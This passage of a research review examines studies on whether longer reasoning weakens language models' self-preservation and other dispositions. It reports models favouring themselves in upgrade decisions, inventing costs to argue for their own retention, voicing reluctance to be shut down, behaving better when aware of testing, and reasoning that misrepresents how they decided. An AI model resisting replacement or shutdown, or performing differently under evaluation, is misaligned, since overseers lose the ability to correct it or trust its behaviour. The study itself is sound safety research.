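Some recent systems have less of the independence that makes outside correction useful. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which develops its evaluators along with the agents they judge. This avoids relying on a test that has become too easy for capable agents. But if the evaluator learns from the same experience as the agent, both may learn the same mistake. Their agreement would be no more reassuring than the agreement among the robot's five rules.

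An agent that values a rule for its own sake has a motive to resist correction, so outside checks are likely to be easiest and most effective early, before the agent comes to value a habit of thought as an end in itself.

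## Does more reasoning weaken self-preservation and other trained dispositions in current models?

An AI system that values staying in operation has a motive to resist correction. Staying in operation is also a standard example of an instrumental value, because an agent can pursue almost any goal better while it is running. Defenders of deliberation hope that it stops agents from valuing means as ends. If they are right, a language model's tendency to preserve itself should weaken when it reasons for longer. Several studies have varied how much models reason and measured the effect on this and other dispositions (stable tendencies to behave in a certain way), with conflicting results.

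### One upgrade, two roles

Asking a model whether it wants to survive reveals little, because safety training may have taught it to say no. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) instead tests models with a decision about a software upgrade. The model recommends either keeping a company's current system or switching to a replacement with better average scores on a few standard tests. It makes this choice twice with the same scores, once in the role of the current system and once in the role of the replacement.

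A company could reasonably keep the old system when the improvement is small, since switching takes work. But a model that weighs only the evidence should give the same advice in both roles. The self-preservation rate is

SPR = (scenarios in which the model favours itself in both roles) / (all scenarios).

A consistent adviser scores 0%. One that flips a coin each time scores 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%.

Across 1,000 scenarios, the replacement was better by about two percentage points on average. Thirteen of the 23 models had self-preservation rates above 40%. The rate was lower with more reasoning in all three comparisons within a model family. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored 69.8% at its low reasoning setting, 54.8% at medium and 37.9% at high. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 85.6% to 41.6% with thinking switched on. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B scored 33.2% and the non-reasoning version scored 76.6%,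 but the two versions also had different training.

Comparing all 23 models gives a much less clear picture. The 13 that reasoned had a lower average rate than the other ten (40% against 48%) but a higher median (44% against 41%). Differences in training evidently matter a great deal, since GPT-5.2-Chat scored 61.3% with reasoning and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 13.8% without it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reasoned, had the lowest rate, 3.5%.

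A low rate doesn't guarantee good judgement either. The table breaks down the answers of four models. (Claude's rate is slightly different here from its main result.)

| Model | Keeps the old system in both roles | Switches in both roles | Favours itself in both roles | Favours the other system in both roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 0.8% | 22.5% | 76.6% | 0.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b (medium) | 2.9% | 41.4% | 54.8% | 0.9% |
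| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 2.5% | 63.3% | 33.2% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.3% | 66.3% | 3.7% | 23.7% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5's advice changed with its role in about 27% of scenarios, not far below the 34% for Qwen3-30B-Thinking. But Claude's changes usually favoured the other system. When the researchers repeated the test with real models and their published results, Claude accepted nearly any model as its replacement, including some with lower scores. Migliarini and colleagues suggest that Claude's safety training may have overcorrected.

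Reasoning can also help a model make a case for itself. One model, playing the current system, noted that its replacement was better on all four tests. It then planned to mention stability, interpretability and integration costs "to argue for retention", although none of these were in the prompt. Biased models often invented such costs when they were the current system and dismissed them when they were the replacement. They did so most when the scores differed by less than two points, where either recommendation was easiest to defend.

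The researchers also gave models the same scores without assigning them a role. Several models gave similar advice with no role and as the replacement, but were much more reluctant to recommend switching when they were the current system. Qwen3-30B-Thinking was an exception, and its advice as the current system was fairly close to its advice with no role. This supports the researchers' suggestion that reasoning helps a model compare the scores independently of its assigned role.

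### Asking a model about being unplugged

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) found a case in which longer reasoning increased expressed self-preservation. The study used multiple-choice questions about survival, such as whether the model is okay with its developers unplugging it because they have built a better assistant. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of its answers that expressed willingness to be turned off fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose slightly for OpenAI's o3, from 72% to 76%, and stayed at about 71% to 72% for DeepSeek R1.

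Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 tended to deny having any sense of self-preservation. With a reasoning budget of 16,384 tokens, it often described a reluctance to stop interacting with people and helping them, though it questioned whether this preference was real or simulated.

These results don't settle which answer better reflects the model's disposition. The quick denial could be a stored response from safety training, and the longer answer could reveal a preference that the denial hid. But a model that writes thousands of words about its own possible death may also start imitating how human authors write about theirs, in which case the reasoning would have produced the preference rather than revealed it.

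The evidence for a general trend is weak. Gema and colleagues tested 15 sets of safety questions and focused on this one because its pattern was clear, while most of the others gave flat or noisy results. Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 date from 2025, and newer models may respond differently.

Their other experiments are more relevant to the regress argument because they show how a cached choice of method can misdirect longer reasoning. In one puzzle, models read about a room of people and the chance that two of them share a birthday, then have to say how many rooms there are. The correct answer is one. Models often recognized the birthday paradox and began applying its solution, and Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 became less accurate as they reasoned for longer. Adding irrelevant puzzles improved o3's accuracy, apparently because the paradox became harder to recognize. During training, the models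 had learned a rule for choosing a method, and they mostly used the extra reasoning to carry out the chosen method.

External evidence helped Claude Opus 4 more than longer reasoning did when it predicted students' grades. Longer reasoning led it to rely less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Showing it 16 other students with their actual grades largely corrected this.

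### The same switch with opposite effects

Turning on a model's reasoning can improve one disposition and worsen another. In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) sent harmful requests to four Qwen3 models with thinking on and off, and used GPT-4.1 to judge the responses. All four models gave harmful responses more often with thinking on. The rate rose from 9.8% to 15.7% for Qwen3-8B, the model whose self-preservation rate had halved, and from 7.6% to 23.1% for the 32-billion-parameter version.

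*Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) also found, on its measure of alignment failures, that Qwen3-8B's score rose from 7.3% without reasoning to 16.6% with 4,096 tokens of reasoning, even though accuracy on ordinary questions improves with more reasoning. To make these results comparable, the table gives the share of undesirable answers in each case.

| Study | Model | Undesirable answer | Least reasoning | Most reasoning |
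|---|---|---|---|---|
| Migliarini and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b | Favours itself in both roles | 69.8% | 37.9% |
| Migliarini and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Favours itself in both roles | 85.6% | 41.6% |
| Gema and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | Objects to being turned off | 40% | 53% |
| Gema and colleagues | o3 | Objects to being turned off | 28% | 24% |
| Yan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Responds harmfully to a harmful request | 9.8% | 15.7% |
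| *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* | Qwen3-8B | Fails the study's alignment measure | 7.3% | 16.6% |

Differences between the tasks probably explain some of the disagreement. The upgrade question includes the scores needed to answer it well, so a model that thinks for longer can compare them more carefully. When a request is harmful, thinking for longer can help the model carry it out. Yan and colleagues report that models with thinking turned on often concentrated on producing, for example, a detailed tutorial and overlooked the reason to refuse.

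The kind of reasoning also seems to matter more than the amount. Yan and colleagues identified several habits that save effort, such as looking for easy confirmation of an initial answer or relying on a familiar option. Inserting a sentence that commits the model to one of these habits led to about 10 percentage points more harmful responses on average than inserting one that steers it away from them. They then trained eight models on worked maths solutions that either contained the habits or had them edited out. Both sets were similar in length and contained nothing harmful. Harmful responses rose by about 15 points on average after training with the habits and by about 2 points after training without them.

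*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) also separates the content of reasoning from its length, by studying choices in which models put protecting a particular subject ahead of the overall consequences. Adding reasoning that favours protection made these choices more likely. Raising the models' own thinking effort made them less common in several models but had no consistent effect across all of them. *HireWatch* (2026), which tests whether models comply with US employment law under pressure, found that the effect of thinking depended on the model and the kind of pressure. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, turning on thinking also meant raising the temperature, which controls randomness, from 0 to 1, so the change can't be attributed to thinking alone.

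These results fit the regress argument's emphasis on cached ways of thinking. A model that has learned to look for confirmation will probably keep doing so with more tokens. But the edited maths solutions suggest that a model can also learn better habits, in which case extra reasoning may do less harm.

Part of the effect may have little to do with deliberation. When users switch off thinking in Qwen3-4B, the prompt contains an empty space where the reasoning would normally go. Yan and colleagues found components of the network that focus on this space, and disabling them made refusal less likely. The model seems to have learned to respond to the format itself, so comparing the model with thinking on and off measures this response as well as the effect of thinking.

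### A disposition that reasoning conceals

A change in a disposition is easier to interpret when researchers know how the model acquired it. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained versions of Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions and answers, varying the share of answers that contained subtly harmful advice. The models then answered questions about their own behaviour, such as whether they would decline resources or powers their task did not require.

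The table shows how far the share of acceptable answers changed, in percentage points, compared with a version trained only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training answers | Change with reasoning on | Change with reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

Reasoning kept a trained disposition towards self-interest out of one model's answers without removing it from the model. Three-quarters of the advice in the model's training data was harmful, yet with reasoning on, it appeared no more self-interested than a model trained on correct advice. It gave far fewer acceptable answers with reasoning off. On the measure closest to self-interest, its internal activity had also moved 71% of the way towards that of the model trained entirely on harmful advice.

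A small amount of reasoning was enough to shrink the change. In a separate experiment on the same model, the change was −20.9 points with no reasoning, −4.7 with up to 256 tokens and −4.4 with up to 4,096. Most of the 256-token runs stopped before the model had finished thinking. Kaplan then replaced the reasoning with 256 tokens of repeated dots or a repeated sentence. With either filler, the change was about −15 points, compared with −22.9 without any reasoning in that experiment, but it is uncertain whether the filler helped.

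Kaplan considers three explanations:

- The harmful training contained no reasoning, so it may mainly have changed how the model answers directly.
- Reasoning may give the model's earlier safety training a chance to reassert itself.
- Reasoning pushes all versions close to a perfect score, which leaves less room for differences to appear.

The last explanation can't account for a 30-point gap, but the other two are hard to separate. If reasoning restores the effects of safety training, it is correcting the new disposition with an older one. If the harmful training didn't change how the model behaves after reasoning, the model may not be correcting anything. Training it on harmful answers that include reasoning would help distinguish the two. If the protection then disappeared, that would be evidence that the original training changed only direct answers.

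After training on entirely harmful advice, the model gave a misaligned answer after acceptable reasoning in 22 of 335 replies, which make up about two-fifths of the misaligned answers in that group. Only 5 replies combined misaligned reasoning with an acceptable answer, so the model did not generally form a bad intention in its reasoning and then hide it. These counts are rough because the automated scorer had been checked on answers but not on reasoning. Still, they suggest that a model can reason acceptably and then give an answer that reflects its harmful training.

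One possibility is that such a model has good values but fails to act on them. Qian and He (2026), in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, distinguish a model that has learned the wrong values from one that fails to produce the best answer by the values it has. They measure the second kind of failure as

(expected utility of ideal reasoning) − (expected utility of the model's reasoning).

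In maths, a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so this measure is the error rate. On school maths problems, the error rate of Tülu-3-8B, a small model, fell from 0.858 without reasoning to 0.152 with a limit of 256 reasoning tokens. Raising the limit to 2,048 tokens reduced it only to 0.123. Longer reasoning helped the models much less on competition maths.

Qian and He therefore show that more reasoning can reduce mistakes, with diminishing returns, but they do not measure self-preservation or similar dispositions. The difference between a mistake and a disposition still matters for Kaplan's 22 replies, because an answer that conflicts with the reasoning before it could as easily be a lapse as a sign of a hidden goal. Researchers could test for a hidden goal by looking for a consistent lean, since lapses should be scattered across questions and split fairly evenly between self-interested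 and unduly modest answers.

### What else could explain the changes?

Migliarini and colleagues assign each model a role, and a model might defend its assigned system as a lawyer defends a client. When they told Qwen3-30B-Instruct to put the company's utility above its own interests, its self-preservation rate fell from 76.6% to 48.3%, and when they told it to accept replacement, the rate fell to 32.1%. The model had apparently taken the original prompt at least partly as permission to argue for itself. The remaining 32.1% could reflect a stronger tendency to preserve itself or a failure to follow instructions. More reasoning might lower the rate simply by helping a model realize that the company wants impartial advice.

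A model might also behave better because it recognizes that it is being tested. Adding "This is an evaluation" to the prompt reduced the rate for Qwen3-30B-Thinking from 33.2% to 19.7%, but slightly increased it for the version that doesn't reason. If reasoning helps models recognize tests, it could improve their scores without making them safer in ordinary use.

To check this, Migliarini and colleagues altered two models' internal activity to make them less aware of being tested. If awareness had been hiding self-preservation, the rate should have risen. It barely changed in Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B and fell from 33.2% to 22.4% in Qwen3-30B-Thinking. But Qwen's results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of about 15 points, so the fall is weak evidence. Making Nemotron more aware of testing reduced its rate from 56.7% to 39.9%, which suggests that awareness can matter when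 it is present. Kaplan's questions also looked like tests, with an average rating of about 6 out of 7, but the changes were no smaller or larger for the questions that looked most like tests.

What a model says it would do may differ from what it does. Gema and colleagues ask for stated preferences. In the upgrade experiment, the model gives a recommendation, which is closer to an action, but nobody switches it off as a result. Responses to harmful requests are the most direct evidence, because providing dangerous instructions is itself the harmful act. Kaplan cites a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which further safety training made a misaligned model look safe in conversation, but it still misbehaved when carrying out tasks as an agent. Similarly, a model that expresses less concern for self-preservation might still act to preserve itself if it controlled its own servers.

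Models can do some reasoning without writing it down. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models that predict text better after their initial training also solve problems better without written reasoning. Some architectural changes also improve this ability. Turning off written reasoning therefore doesn't turn off all reasoning, and more remains in some models than in others.

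Unwritten reasoning makes comparisons between models especially difficult. Suppose a weak model needs 500 written tokens to reach the conclusion that a replacement is better, and a strong model reaches it before writing anything. Turning on written reasoning will change the weak model's advice much more, even if the two have the same disposition. If the strong model favours itself at every setting, its disposition may withstand deliberation, or the written reasoning may have added little to the unwritten reasoning. Comparing settings within one model avoids some of this problem, but unwritten reasoning may still affect the answer.

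The written reasoning may also be a poor guide to how the model reached its answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that models often reach correct answers to school maths problems through invalid written steps, especially on harder problems. If something similar happens with questions about shutdown, written reasoning that sounds impartial doesn't prove that the model reached its answer impartially.

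### Is self-preservation a cached instrumental value?

None of these studies shows whether a model's self-preservation is a cached instrumental value, because they measure what the model does now and not how it came to do it.

A model can learn self-preservation by imitating examples. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes training a model on answers that treat its continued operation as worth protecting. The trained model argued against shutdown in new conversations, pointing to losses such as unfinished work. These are instrumental reasons, but the model learned to give them from examples, not by discovering that staying in operation helped it finish its work. Kaplan's models likewise became more self-interested after training on bad medical advice, where gaining resources had never served any goal. So we can't tell where the disposition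 came from by looking at a model's self-preserving answer or the reasons it gives.

A model could also resist shutdown without a stored value for self-preservation, because it works out that shutdown would prevent it from finishing its current task. More reasoning could then increase self-preservation by making that connection clearer. An outdated stored value might weaken with reasoning, while an imitated attitude could weaken or strengthen depending on what the model writes as it reasons. Whether self-preservation increases or decreases with more reasoning therefore doesn't identify its cause.

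Migliarini and colleagues came closest to a devaluation test in a variation that described the replacement as a fine-tuned version of the current system. If a model values staying in operation only as a means to its goals, its own survival should matter less when its successor has much the same goals. The self-preservation rate fell from 76.6% to 67.9% in Qwen3-30B-Instruct and from 33.2% to 16.7% in the reasoning version. One would expect the larger fall in the reasoning version if deliberation makes an agent more sensitive to whether a means is still useful.

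But the same result would follow if the model valued survival for its own sake and regarded the successor as itself. The prompt also doesn't specify that the successor has the same goals. Results varied widely between runs, so the size of the fall in the reasoning version is uncertain.

A better experiment would create the instrumental value and then remove its purpose. Researchers could train one model on long simulated projects that earn points only if the model is still running at the end, with occasional chances to avoid shutdown. A second model would train on the same projects, but a successor would always finish them if it was shut down, so staying running would earn nothing extra. Both models would then face new projects in which a successor finishes the work. The researchers would confirm that each model can predict that the successor will do so. They would then vary how much each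 model reasons before choosing whether to spend points on avoiding shutdown.

If the first model alone spent points, and stopped doing so when it reasoned for longer, this would be good evidence that training had cached an instrumental value and that deliberation could override it. If it kept spending points after extensive reasoning in which it correctly stated that its survival would not help the project, it would come much closer to meeting the conditions for terminalization set out earlier. The researchers would still need to repeat the test in a setting that the model did not recognize as a test.
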